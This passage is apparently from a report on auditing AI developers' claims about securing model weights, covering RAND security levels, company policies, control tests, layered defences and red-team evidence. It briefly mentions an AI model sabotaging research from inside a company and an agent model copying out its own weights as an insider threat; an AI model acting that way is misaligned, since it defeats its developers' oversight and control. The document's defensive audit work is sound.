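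A developer's claim must cover both threats in SL3's definition, "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", to match that level, because RAND did not intend the "or" to let developers choose between them.

### Why Anthropic excluded insiders

Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog in Anthropic's policy, ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that many people would use an unrestricted model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It thought employees did not change the risk much because few would be able to steal the weights. The other danger was a model sabotaging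 research from inside the company, which requires no theft.

The argument has some force. If an outsider can get dangerous answers with a clever prompt, guarding the weights against a few trusted employees may not be the best use of a security budget. But limiting the number of possible thieves only makes theft less likely and doesn't reduce the harm it would do. If one employee posts the weights online, everyone who downloads them gets an unrestricted copy, and Anthropic can't fix that as it might fix a jailbreak.

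An auditor matching Anthropic's claim to SL3 has to determine how much security the company claims to have, whichever side is right about how much it needs. If Anthropic excludes an attacker from its claim, that attacker is out of scope, even if the reason for the exclusion is good.

The policy also mentions RAND directly, but in a recommendation for the industry that readers could easily mistake for Anthropic's own commitment. Anthropic suggests that models capable of replacing scarce weapons experts, or of automating research, would likely need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It writes that it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, and its own plan for the weapons threshold is protection "at least as strong as" ASL-3, applied to more uses. ASL-3 leaves out malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, but the industry recommendation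 for automated research covers them.

An auditor should not count plans or prototypes as protections of the weights in use. For example, Anthropic (2026) reported in its safety roadmap in October that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. The prototype shows that the company is exploring such practices, but not that they protect the weights in use.

### Claims that straddle two levels

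Restated, Anthropic's claim is that as of 15 July 2026, the weights of its ASL-3 models were highly protected against most non-state outsiders and against insiders with no route to the weights. The claim excludes states that target the company, about ten very capable groups, and insiders who have or can request access. Anthropic promises outcomes and lists ten controls, but does not distinguish between environments. The date comes from *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, which describes the facts as they stood a month before it appeared. The exclusions follow the more detailed wording from February.

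This claim falls between SL2 and SL3. It covers the opportunistic professionals of SL2 and most of the outside groups in SL3, but not the insiders in SL3. The auditor should give the highest level that the claim covers in full and then name the other attackers it covers, as in "SL2, and most outside OC3 groups, but not insiders with access to the weights". This records the protection against criminal groups without implying protection against insiders. Google's SL2+ needs a different note, because Google names both kinds of OC3 attacker but promises less protection against them.

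Such a sentence is longer than a number, but a reader can act on it. A government worried about criminal gangs and one worried about disgruntled researchers would draw opposite conclusions from the same "2.5". Whether a fraction can ever be a fair summary is a question of scoring. The auditor should also keep the reported outside ratings of these companies separate at this stage, because they are not the developers' claims.

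### Claims about controls, with no attacker named

Some developers describe their security measures without specifying which attackers they are meant to stop. The August report's list of ten controls would be an example if it stood alone. It includes limits on outgoing bandwidth, a second approver for access to weights, a list of permitted software, hardware security keys and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Several of the controls resemble items in RAND's SL2 and SL3 benchmarks, so a reader might infer a security level from them.

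The names of the controls do not support that inference. With a bandwidth limit of one megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in about 12 days, within the several months that an OC3 operation can last. At RAND's lower example rate, the same theft would take almost 300 years. Anthropic's February description gives no rate. ai.rud.is adds that the August report contains redacted caveats on six of the ten controls but doesn't identify which six, so an outsider can't rely on the description of any one of them.

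A control's absence from a developer's list is also weak evidence that the developer lacks it. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 that included decoy weights and an insider threat programme, both in RAND's SL3 benchmark. Neither is among the ten controls Anthropic lists, but Anthropic describes those ten as "notable", not as a complete inventory. An auditor can compare a list like this with a benchmark item by item, but can match it to the definition of a level only if the developer names the attacker the controls are meant to stop.

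The table shows how much the wording varies among four other developers. It covers the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. An auditor should check for later versions before relying on the table.

| Developer | Claim in brief | What can be matched | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
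| OpenAI | Kinds of controls for models with "High" capability, such as access management, monitoring and independent audits | Individual controls, against a benchmark | Any level's definition, because no class of attacker sets the standard |
| Meta | Access for a small group, with protections against hacking and theft; for the most dangerous models, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | The limit on access, in part | Any level's definition, because it names no attacker |
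| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information | The outside half of SL3, possibly | The attacker's resources; whether insiders count |
| Microsoft | Protection of high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats | SL3's attackers, both halves | Full SL3, because of the word "most"; which environments |

Microsoft's wording is the closest to RAND's. xAI's is harder to match to a level than it first appears, because it refers to motivated non-state actors, which include both a lone amateur and a gang with $1 million. Meta promises an outcome without specifying an attacker. Because no company can prevent theft by everyone, that promise is no easier to match to a level than a bare list of controls.

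### What the European code requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives auditors one way to identify the attackers when a developer's claim doesn't name them. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most capable models to define a security goal that specifies which attackers their measures are meant to resist. The goal must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, and it must take account of what the developer's models can do now and are likely to do later.

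These categories cover both halves of OC3, but the code does not set a RAND level. The third draft, from March 2025, called for at least the SL3 goal or an equivalent. The final text drops that reference and does not specify how much money, time or access the attackers have. Two developers could therefore both comply while one prepares for a gang with $10,000 and the other for a gang with $1 million. METR (2025) has published a sample framework based mainly on this chapter, but warns that it may not fully adhere to the code, so copying it does not show compliance.

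OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. An auditor can ask any company that signed that chapter to show its security goal, even if the company's public policy names no attacker. This would be especially useful at Anthropic, whose security goal under the code may cover insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out. The code requires protection against insiders without distinguishing sophisticated ones from others, and Anthropic says in its policy that it will handle legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents.

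Google's version 3.1 changes closely follow the code's categories. In its changelog, Google describes SL2+ as protection against "non-state actors and insider threats" but does not cite the code as the reason.

### One environment read as the whole company

Even a claim that clearly names its attackers can mislead if it is true of only one place where the weights are stored. In February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Gov, a version of its models for national security work, which runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users must hold security clearances and work from accredited networks. These restrictions don't show that Anthropic protects its weights from foreign states everywhere, because the most capable Claude Gov model at the time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also offered commercially through ordinary cloud platforms. A spy who wanted that model's abilities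 could look for a commercial copy instead.

RAND lists finding a less secure copy of the weights as an attack vector, so a strong claim about a government cloud does little to show that the whole company meets a given level. According to ai.rud.is, the August report warns that Anthropic's exposure increases as new computing capacity comes online at providers with uneven security.

The opposite mistake is to treat any failure at a supplier as a failure to protect the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and could send requests to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody accessed the weights. The incident is relevant to a claim about who can use the model, which RAND's levels do not cover. It is little evidence against a claim that thieves can't copy the model, unless the same flaw also brought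 the contractors closer to the stored weights.

To avoid both mistakes, the auditor should ask for a list of every place where complete copies of the weights are stored or run, including other companies' machines, and note which parts of the claim apply to each. For copies at a cloud provider, the list should also show whether the developer counts the provider's technicians as insiders or outsiders, since a claim that excludes insiders could otherwise exclude the technicians without anyone noticing. If the developer can vouch for only some of the copies, the auditor can match those copies to a level but should not assign a level to the whole company.

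## Turning the recommended controls into tests

Once an auditor knows which weights, places and attackers a claim covers, they need to find out which controls the developer has in place. They can't simply tick off each item in the benchmark for the level, because RAND wrote the benchmarks as advice to security teams and left many details for those teams to settle. Two competent auditors at the same company could read "substantial funding" differently and disagree about whether the company has the SL3 controls.

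RAND presents each benchmark twice, as a short label in a summary table and in full in an appendix. The auditor should work from the appendix, because the labels can make a control seem looser or stricter than it is. At SL1, the appendix specifies at least 128-bit encryption, both in storage and over untrusted networks, whereas the label, "Weight encryption (best effort)", suggests that any attempt would pass. At SL2, a developer meets the appendix's requirement for guarded data centres by using a standard cloud provider, although the label suggests that the auditor needs to visit the site.

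### Four kinds of control

Even with the full wording, only some controls are ready to test. The table sorts examples by what the auditor has to settle first.

| Kind of control | Examples | What to settle before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | SL2: hardware security keys; weights on servers only. SL3: a minimum size for the security team | Which systems and people count |
| Needs a threshold | SL3: an "elite external team" with "substantial funding"; weights in a "small number" of locations | How much is enough |
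| Points to another standard | SL3: NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3. SL4: SLSA Level 3 | Which edition, and how much of it applies |
| Depends on immature technology | SL4: confidential computing. SL5: tamperproof devices that run a model | Whether a product with the required properties exists |

Most of RAND's figures are examples, so even checkable controls need some care. At SL2, staff devices might have to install security updates within 7 days and production systems within 21. At SL3, critical updates might be due within two days on staff devices and seven on production systems. All four figures follow an "e.g.", so a developer that takes three days to update staff devices at SL3 has not clearly failed the control. The auditor can adopt RAND's figures as defaults, tell the developer in advance and ask it to justify any departure.

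An auditor can use the attacker class to set a threshold for some vague phrases. SL3 calls for a red team (outsiders the developer pays to attack it) with enough funding for complicated attacks. An OC3 operation can involve ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million, so two consultants working for a fortnight are not enough. RAND also describes suitable members, such as veterans of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days. An auditor can check the red team's record of finding and exploiting flaws.

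Some of the recommended controls set no clear standard to test against. At SL4, the security team should have "'unreasonable' power" to refuse compromises, and the company should spend a "nonnegligible portion" of its budget on security. The team's power can't be measured with a number, so the auditor can ask for every case in the past year in which the team tried to block or delay a launch, and check whether it succeeded.

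References to other standards save RAND from writing out hundreds of requirements, but they bring in those standards' own gaps and revisions:

- **Zero trust.** The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a maturity model for "zero trust", the practice of checking every request even if it comes from inside the network. RAND assigns its four stages, from "Traditional" to "Optimal", to SL1 through SL4.
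- **NIST SP 800-171.** This standard is for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. RAND cites its second revision, while NIST's 2024 test procedures match the third, so the auditor has to state which one applies.
- **CMMC Level 3.** The US defence department had not finished this certification when RAND wrote, so the benchmark lists its measures for "future implementation".
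- **SLSA Level 3.** Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts grades the evidence of how a supplier built a program. RAND warns that it does not cover the other software a program depends on, which the auditor must check separately.

At SL5, RAND recommends that the casing of the tamperproof device conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that US standard for cryptographic hardware has only four levels.

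Confidential computing is hard to test fairly because the technology is immature. RAND lists it at SL4 with the words "when available", which a developer could use as an excuse indefinitely. The appendix is more useful because it specifies that the protected hardware must resist physical attack, keep the decryption key inside, and run only audited code that outputs nothing but the model's response. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, had no protection against physical attack. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial products still excluded such attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code.

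A developer that switches on this feature in its Blackwell chips has therefore improved its security without implementing the SL4 control. The auditor should test for the properties the control requires rather than for a product name. If nothing on the market has them, "no suitable product on this date" is a more accurate result than a pass or a fail.

### How to write a test

Tests can be modelled on NIST's SP 800-53A, which contains procedures for assessing the security controls catalogued in SP 800-53. According to NIST's summary, reproduced in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, assessments are about whether controls are in place and meet their goals, and "are not about checklists" or simple pass/fail results. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these procedures to SP 800-171.

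Each procedure starts with an objective, split into statements that an assessor can find true or false. For privileged accounts, which can change how a system works, Ross and Pillitteri use three statements: the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, only those people hold them, and the holders use an ordinary account for everything else.

The assessor then gathers evidence in up to three ways. They can *examine* documents, settings and logs, *interview* the people who run or use the control, and *test* the control by operating it under set conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. The assessor chooses how deeply to look and how many items to cover, and marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

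This method needs two adjustments for an audit of model weights. First, "other than satisfied" can mean either that the assessor found a failure or that the assessor could not get enough information. The auditor should report a log that shows a failure separately from a log that the developer refuses to hand over. Second, the method lets the organisation set some of the values it is assessed against. A company that allows 400 people to hold privileged accounts meets the first two statements if it wrote down who they are. When a value matters to a RAND level, the auditor should take it from the benchmark or judge whether the developer's value is good enough.

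A test for the SL2 control on hardware keys could look like this:

- **Objective:** nobody can reach the weights, or code with access to them, without a hardware key.
- **Examine:** the login settings of each system involved, and a month of access logs.
- **Interview:** the staff who replace lost keys.
- **Trial:** log in with a password and a phone code. Log in properly, wait until RAND's example limit of 60 seconds has passed, and try to continue without the key. Then tell the help desk that the key is lost and ask for another way in.
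- **Pass:** every attempt fails, and the logs show no access without a key.

The trial should include a call to the help desk, because an attacker would try that too. The auditor should also write down what counts as a pass before starting, since it is tempting afterwards to explain away a single successful attack.

### A full test of one SL3 control

At SL3, authorised users may work with the weights only through software that "reduces risk of the weights being illegitimately copied". Almost any login screen reduces that risk a little, so almost any developer would pass a test based on this sentence alone. The appendix is much stricter and requires every interface to every copy of the weights to meet at least one approved constraint.

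RAND recommends three constraints, which are certified functions, a limit on output and an isolated room. It also lets the developer's security team reject some of these or add others, so the auditor should start by asking which constraints the team has approved. The objective then has four statements:

1. The developer has a complete list of the copies of the weights and of every way to reach them.
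2. Every interface on the list meets an approved constraint.
3. No user can read the weights by any other route.
4. Nobody can make a full copy without approval for that particular copy from several people, including a senior executive.

The table shows the evidence for each constraint and for copying. Testers should use dummy weights, a file of random numbers with the same format and permissions as the real weights, so that the audit does not create another copy that could be stolen.

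| What the auditor tests | Examine | Interview | Trial | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified functions | The code and the record of its security review | The reviewer who certified it | Call the functions repeatedly to rebuild the dummy weights | Testers recover no more than a tiny share, fixed in advance |
| Limited output | The limit's settings; the list of accounts | Researchers; the engineer who can change the limit | Send random data through all accounts and connections at once | The total stays within the limit |
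| Isolated room | Network settings; entry records | Guards; engineers who work there | Try to connect to the outside; carry a storage device in and out | No connection works, and staff stop the device |
| Full copies | Approvals and logs for the past year | The executive who approves copies | Start a copy with one approval missing | The system refuses, and every past copy has its approvals |

Certified functions need a skilled tester because a function can look harmless and still leak all the model's weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight, which someone could run once for each weight to get the whole model. An engineer could also extract the weights with a function that scores the model's errors using any formula the user chooses and returns the score. A reviewer who checked only whether the code copies the weight file would approve both functions. RAND suggests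 narrower functions, such as one that accepts only text and returns only the model's output.

An auditor has to calculate the output limit, because RAND's example figures are inconsistent. RAND suggests limiting output to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. But it also advises treating the model as at most a tenth of its actual size, because a thief could store each weight less precisely or take only part of the model. That reduces the effective size to 100 gigabytes and the limit to 1 gigabyte a year, or about 114 kilobytes an hour. RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour is more than three times that.

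RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take the effective 100 gigabytes in two months, well within the time available to an OC3 operation. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years. The same control could therefore pass a test that uses one account but fail a test that uses all 50. Elsewhere in the SL3 benchmark, RAND allows 100 people this kind of access, which would cut the time to one month.

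The result also depends on the model's size. If the model were ten terabytes, the thief with 50 accounts would need 20 months. The auditor has to set the effective size, the yearly percentage and the number of accounts before the trial, and apply the limit to all the accounts combined.

### Sampling, and passing on paper

The auditor should repeat the test in each of RAND's five environments, because the likely weak point differs. In training, it is often the checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during a run. In research, it is the tools, and RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings fails all three constraints because it gives the user full access to the weights. If researchers use such tools on the full model outside an isolated room, the developer fails the second statement.

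When the developer serves the model itself, whether to its own staff or to the public, the auditor should ask how engineers get access during an emergency. When another organisation runs the model on its own premises, the auditor should ask whether that organisation's administrators can read the weights.

A basic sample, as NIST describes it, represents each type of object and includes enough of each type. That is reasonable for most controls, but a thief needs only one unprotected copy. If three of 300 servers have the wrong settings and the auditor picks 30 at random, the chance of including at least one of the three is only about 27 percent. It is better to scan the settings of all 300 automatically and sample only for trials that people must run by hand. That sample should include the machines most likely to be different, such as those in the newest data centre or any that an engineer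 set up manually.

This control can look perfect to an auditor who reads only documents. A developer might have a clear policy, a certified interface and a year of clean logs. Then a researcher mentions in an interview that when a training run crashes at night, the engineer on duty copies the latest checkpoint to a spare server and opens it with an ordinary debugging tool. The spare server is not on the developer's list, so nobody collected its logs. The list is incomplete, the engineer can read the weights without using the certified interface, and nobody approved the copy. Three of the four statements are therefore false in the training environment, although all four may still be true of the public service. This is a good reason to interview people before choosing the sample.

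### The SL5 Standard

An auditor who had to write every test this way would need months, and another auditor's tests would differ. Thiergart and colleagues have done part of this work for the top level. Their SL5 Standard has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control and personnel security. All but one, an inventory of suppliers, have a number from SP 800-53. An entry gives NIST's text, fills in some of its blanks and adds guidance for AI developers. An auditor can also use a control's number to look up an assessment procedure in SP 800-53A, which NIST has updated to match SP 800-53.

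The SL5 Standard's control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is similar to RAND's limits on outgoing data. Both call for hardware that caps the flow. RAND's SL5 benchmark limits outgoing data from its isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month. The SL5 Standard only requires a cap that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and lists the right threshold as an open question. It also requires regular attempts to get data out, but lets the developer decide how often.

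RAND counts data moved on discs towards the 50 gigabytes, whereas the SL5 Standard deals with physical media separately. Under the Standard, a transfer too large for the capped connection must travel on encrypted physical media, so an auditor who tested only the cables would miss the largest transfers.

AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", requires two people to approve certain actions. The SL5 Standard lets the developer choose which actions, "with emphasis on" those involving protected models or their encryption keys, so a developer could pass by listing only a few. For operations on weights, one of the two people must hold the highest of five staff clearance levels. RAND's nearest control, at SL3, is narrower but easier to test. It requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody may bypass this by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting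 a known flaw. An auditor can try all three ways of bypassing approval.

The SL5 Standard therefore gives auditors better structure than RAND's benchmark but sometimes less to measure. The draft is also incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information, but have not yet mapped the two standards to each other. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the buildings comply, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance.

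It does not cover SL3 or SL4 because the task force behind it focuses on SL5. The task force aims to let American AI companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### RAND's AI security tool

RAND's later *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers advice on securing AI systems of any type, with an online tool that recommends controls based on the user's answers. Its table for model weights lists 19 controls, each with an identifier. MW.SSI-1, for instance, is to store weights on secure servers and not on local devices, which is close to RAND's wording for SL2. Identifiers make findings easier to compare, because two auditors who both cite MW.SSI-1 mean the same control.

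The entries are otherwise less precise than the benchmarks. MW.SSI-2, for example, is to isolate weight storage "to prevent external access and interaction", which could describe anything from a firewall to the separate hardware of SL4. RAND's table gives no thresholds, security levels or classes of attacker. It also has no entry for limiting outgoing data or requiring approval by two people.

The table lists the threats that each control addresses, which the 2024 benchmarks don't, but the lists are less useful because 16 of the 19 entries include the same threat, "Model Theft". RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, another part of the guide, ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats they address. A control that helps a little against many threats could therefore rank above one that is essential against a particular attacker. Hodgson and colleagues don't intend the guide to replace compliance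 frameworks, and an auditor can't use it to decide whether a developer is at SL3.

### Filling the gap at SL3 and SL4

Neither resource has a set of tests for SL3 and SL4, the levels Google DeepMind recommends for models that accelerate or automate AI research. At SL3, the procedures by Ross and Pillitteri cover what RAND borrows from SP 800-171, such as account management and staff training, but not interfaces to the weights, output quotas or decoy copies. At SL4, the auditor also has to write tests for the hardware limit on outgoing data and for four independent security layers.

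To save time, an auditor could fill in the blanks of a numbered SP 800-53 control with RAND's details. For SL3, the auditor could apply AC-3(2), on dual authorization, to every change to sensitive code and every full copy of the weights. For SL4, the auditor could fill in SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, with RAND's example limit of 5 percent of the weights' size per year and its requirement for software that continually tries to send data out.

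The SL4 figure is higher than the 1 percent at SL3, but it covers every continuous connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. For a one-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second for the whole protected site. A developer that serves millions of people from one such site is almost certainly over the limit, and the auditor can work this out before visiting. RAND says the right percentage needs more research, so the auditor should print the chosen figure next to the result. A reader who thinks 5 percent is too generous can then see that the pass depended on it.

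## Why having every control does not prove the attacker is stopped

Suppose an auditor has confirmed every control in the SL3 benchmark, and the developer now wants to announce that criminal groups and dishonest employees can't steal its weights. The auditor's work supports that announcement only if four conditions hold:

1. The list is complete, so OC3 attackers have no route to the weights that it leaves open.
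2. Each control stops the attack it is for, as well as running with the right settings.
3. The controls fail independently, so one mistake or one stolen password doesn't defeat several at once.
4. The attackers are no stronger and no more persistent than RAND assumed.

RAND's feasibility scores assume a company with SL1 protection, so the OC1 column shows how amateurs fare against the controls meant to stop them. Amateurs score 3, a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, for social engineering, using exposed passwords and exploiting flaws that already have a fix. These are only first steps towards the weights, but they can succeed about half the time even when a company has every control on the SL1 list.

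### Routes the list leaves open

RAND expects some attack vectors to be unknown even to experts, so nobody can show that its list of 38 is complete. An auditor can still look for specific gaps, and later work suggests at least two.

AI companies increasingly let models work as agents, which carry out tasks on their own and may have access to the company's internal systems. None of RAND's 38 attack vectors covers a model copying out its own weights, whether because an outsider has manipulated it or because it picked up unwanted aims in training. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their first draft contains no controls specific to it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what the field should work on. Studying how AI systems might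 attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness.

The other gap is that an attacker can steal the weights through a series of steps that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and report that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. A control that checks each operation separately would pass all its tests and still let the weights leak out.

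Auditors can look for attack routes that the benchmark misses by hiring attackers and giving them a goal instead of the benchmark's list of controls. Auditors should then check which of the attempted routes have no matching control in the benchmark. If there are several, the benchmark is a poor guide to this company's security, even if every attempt failed.

### Controls that run correctly and still fail

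In 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt its connections. According to RAND, attackers had reportedly been exploiting it for months. During those months, an auditor could have found that a company used reputable encryption software with the right settings, and correctly marked the control as implemented, even though the company was vulnerable.

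Security controls fail often enough that developers should plan for it. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws reported in OpenSSL over nine years, and expects capable attackers to know of several unreported flaws at any time. A strong security culture doesn't prevent every breach. Spyware infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, which sells security software. Formal certification doesn't guarantee security either, since researchers have broken certified products.

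Failures can be harder to notice in controls that depend on people. A test of two-person approval might show that the system refuses any change with only one approver, but the second approval adds little protection if that approver clicks "yes" without reading the change. With the security chief's permission, the auditor could submit 20 changes that each contain a planted weakness and count how many the approvers catch. If they catch six, the system enforces two approvals as configured, but the approvers would miss most malicious changes of that kind.

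Developers could measure more controls this way than they usually try to. An auditor can time how long the security team takes to notice a copied decoy file, or count how many staff report a suspicious offer of money. Each result still covers a single control, but unlike the control's settings, it shows how the control affects an attack.

### Layers that fail together

If each of RAND's four independent layers at SL4 fails against 10 percent of attacks, and the failures are unrelated, an attack gets past all four with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in 10,000 attempts. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses similar figures to explain why safety engineers like layered defences. Four techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together a hundredth as often as a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time, if their failures were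 independent.

Independence is doing nearly all the work in that calculation. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes how to include a shared cause of failure. For two barriers, the chance that both fail is:

q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

Here q_cc is the chance that a single cause defeats both barriers, and q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each fails for its own reasons when no such cause is present. For four layers that each fail 10 percent of the time, with a 2 percent chance of a shared cause, the chance that all of them fail is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 2 percent, which is 200 times the original figure. Doubling the number of layers to the eight required at SL5 would leave it at 2 percent, so reducing it much requires dealing with the shared cause.

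A second defence adds less protection if it tends to fail when the first does. *Defense in Depth* (2019) calculates the chance that both fail by multiplying their individual failure probabilities together, then by a factor f, which is 1 if they fail independently and higher if they tend to fail together. If two layers each fail 10 percent of the time, both fail 1 percent of the time when f is 1 and 5 percent when f is 5. When f is 10, the second layer fails whenever the first does and adds nothing. The paper concludes that adding defences becomes a worse substitute for improving them as dependence grows. A developer with four closely related layers might therefore gain more from strengthening one of them than from adding a fifth.

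Doing the work twice is a poor way to get independent results. In an experiment recounted in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of software to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, and again found that many failed together. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

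The AI results are relevant to developers' own defences because AI may write the code for them. About half of Google's new code was AI-generated by early 2026, according to Gekker and colleagues. If the same model writes the code for a data limit and for the monitor that should detect when the limit fails, a single weakness in that model could affect both.

The causes that make several layers fail together are often mundane. Even at SL1, RAND recommends single sign-on, which lets staff reach many systems through one login. Single sign-on leaves attackers fewer login systems to try, but whoever takes over the login system may get through several layers at once. The same risk comes from an engineer who can change both the output limit and the logs, or a cloud provider whose technicians can reach two layers.

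Testing every layer separately, as RAND's rule requires, finds weak layers but not shared causes of failure, because two layers that depend on the same password may both pass. For each pair of layers, the auditor should also ask which single person, credential, supplier or program could defeat both. The testers should then be given control of it, for example through an administrator's account, and see how many layers they can defeat.

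Developers can make a shared failure less likely by building layers from different technologies, suppliers and power sources. For connections between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, following the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two". If one supplier's product has a flaw, the other's should still work. But if one administrator manages both devices, an attacker could defeat both by bribing that person.

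### Stronger attackers and repeated attempts

RAND's attacker classes describe resources, which an auditor can't observe from the developer's side. A criminal group might stay within the OC3 budget and still use a tool that only a state could have built. One of the breaches RAND cites gave WikiLeaks many CIA hacking tools, and anyone who obtains such tools can skip years of development. AI assistance may also let a small group do the work of a larger one. An SL3 benchmark that would stop the attackers RAND had in mind could therefore fail against a group of the same size and budget.

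The number of attempts matters as much as their strength. RAND defines SL4 as likely to thwart "most" standard operations by leading institutions, and a system that stops 95 percent of them would easily meet that definition. But if 20 such operations each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Those powers have many other targets, but a leading AI developer might plausibly attract 20 operations from several states over a few years.

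The table combines repeated attempts with the figures for layers. Every layer in it fails 10 percent of the time.

| Layers | Chance of a shared failure | Chance that one operation succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| 8 | 2% | 2% | 33% |

These totals assume that the operations succeed or fail independently, which is too pessimistic in one respect. Suppose the 5 percent instead expresses the auditor's doubt about whether the system has a lasting flaw that any OC4 team would find. Then all 20 operations succeed or all 20 fail, and the overall chance of theft stays at 5 percent. The actual chance is probably between 5 and 64 percent. It rises if attackers learn from each failure, and falls if the developer detects them and repairs the weaknesses they used.

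A claim about resistance should therefore specify a number of attempts or a time period. For example, a developer that stops 95 percent of OC4 operations would have to raise that to about 99.5 percent to keep the chance of a theft below roughly 10 percent over 20 independent attempts.

If a developer has never detected a theft, that is only weak evidence that attackers have been stopped. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

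### What attack exercises add

An attack exercise by a red team tests the combined system, including flaws that nobody put on a list and layers that share a weakness. RAND's benchmarks already include such exercises:

- SL2 requires a penetration test by an accredited outside organisation before the developer considers the system secure.
- SL3 gives its elite outside team the system's design and code, employee credentials and generally any other access that would let it test a different part of the system.
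- SL4 adds software inside the protected environment that tries to copy itself and contact the outside world. It also adds a team that starts at the server holding the weights and looks for a way out.
- SL5 adds a dedicated team that searches for new zero-days and other flaws relevant to the system.

Red-teaming is the most useful item on the list, but an auditor learns little by confirming only that a programme exists. The developer should also hand over the results, including how long the testers worked, what access they started with, what the rules forbade and how far they got. Even a failed attack is informative, because a defence that stopped the testers only at the last of four layers is much weaker than one that stopped them at the first. The auditor should find out whether the defenders noticed the attack and whether anyone repeated it after the repairs.

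A successful attack is usually clear evidence because it shows a working route, but a failed one proves much less. If attackers had a 45 percent chance of success each time, they would still fail five times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Five failures in five comparable trials are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That upper limit falls to 26 percent after ten straight failures and to 14 percent after 20. Getting it below 5 percent takes 59.

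The trials must also be comparable, which is hard to achieve. Five tests by one firm with the same tools are closer to one trial than to five, because the firm will probably overlook the same routes each time. A developer that fixes problems between tests improves its security but also changes the system under test, so earlier failed attacks become weaker evidence about the current system. Few developers could run 59 comparable trials on a system that changes every week.

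A failed attack is even weaker evidence of security when the testers are weak. Suppose a full-strength team would break into 70 percent of insecure companies and 10 percent of secure ones. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a company is secure should raise that estimate to 75 percent after a failed attack and lower it to about 12 percent after a successful one. If a rushed team would break into only 20 percent of insecure companies and 5 percent of secure ones, its failure should raise the auditor's estimate from 50 percent to only 54 percent. Gekker and colleagues warn that tests with too few resources or too many restrictions can create a false sense of security, and that the field has no common standard for elite red-teaming.

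*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar distinction in reviewing a developer that promised "advanced security red teaming" for its high-risk models. It treats red-teaming as a way to gather evidence, not as proof, and says the developer should explain in advance why its protections should be enough. An auditor can then direct the testers at the most important assumption in that explanation.

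### Test budgets and attackers' budgets

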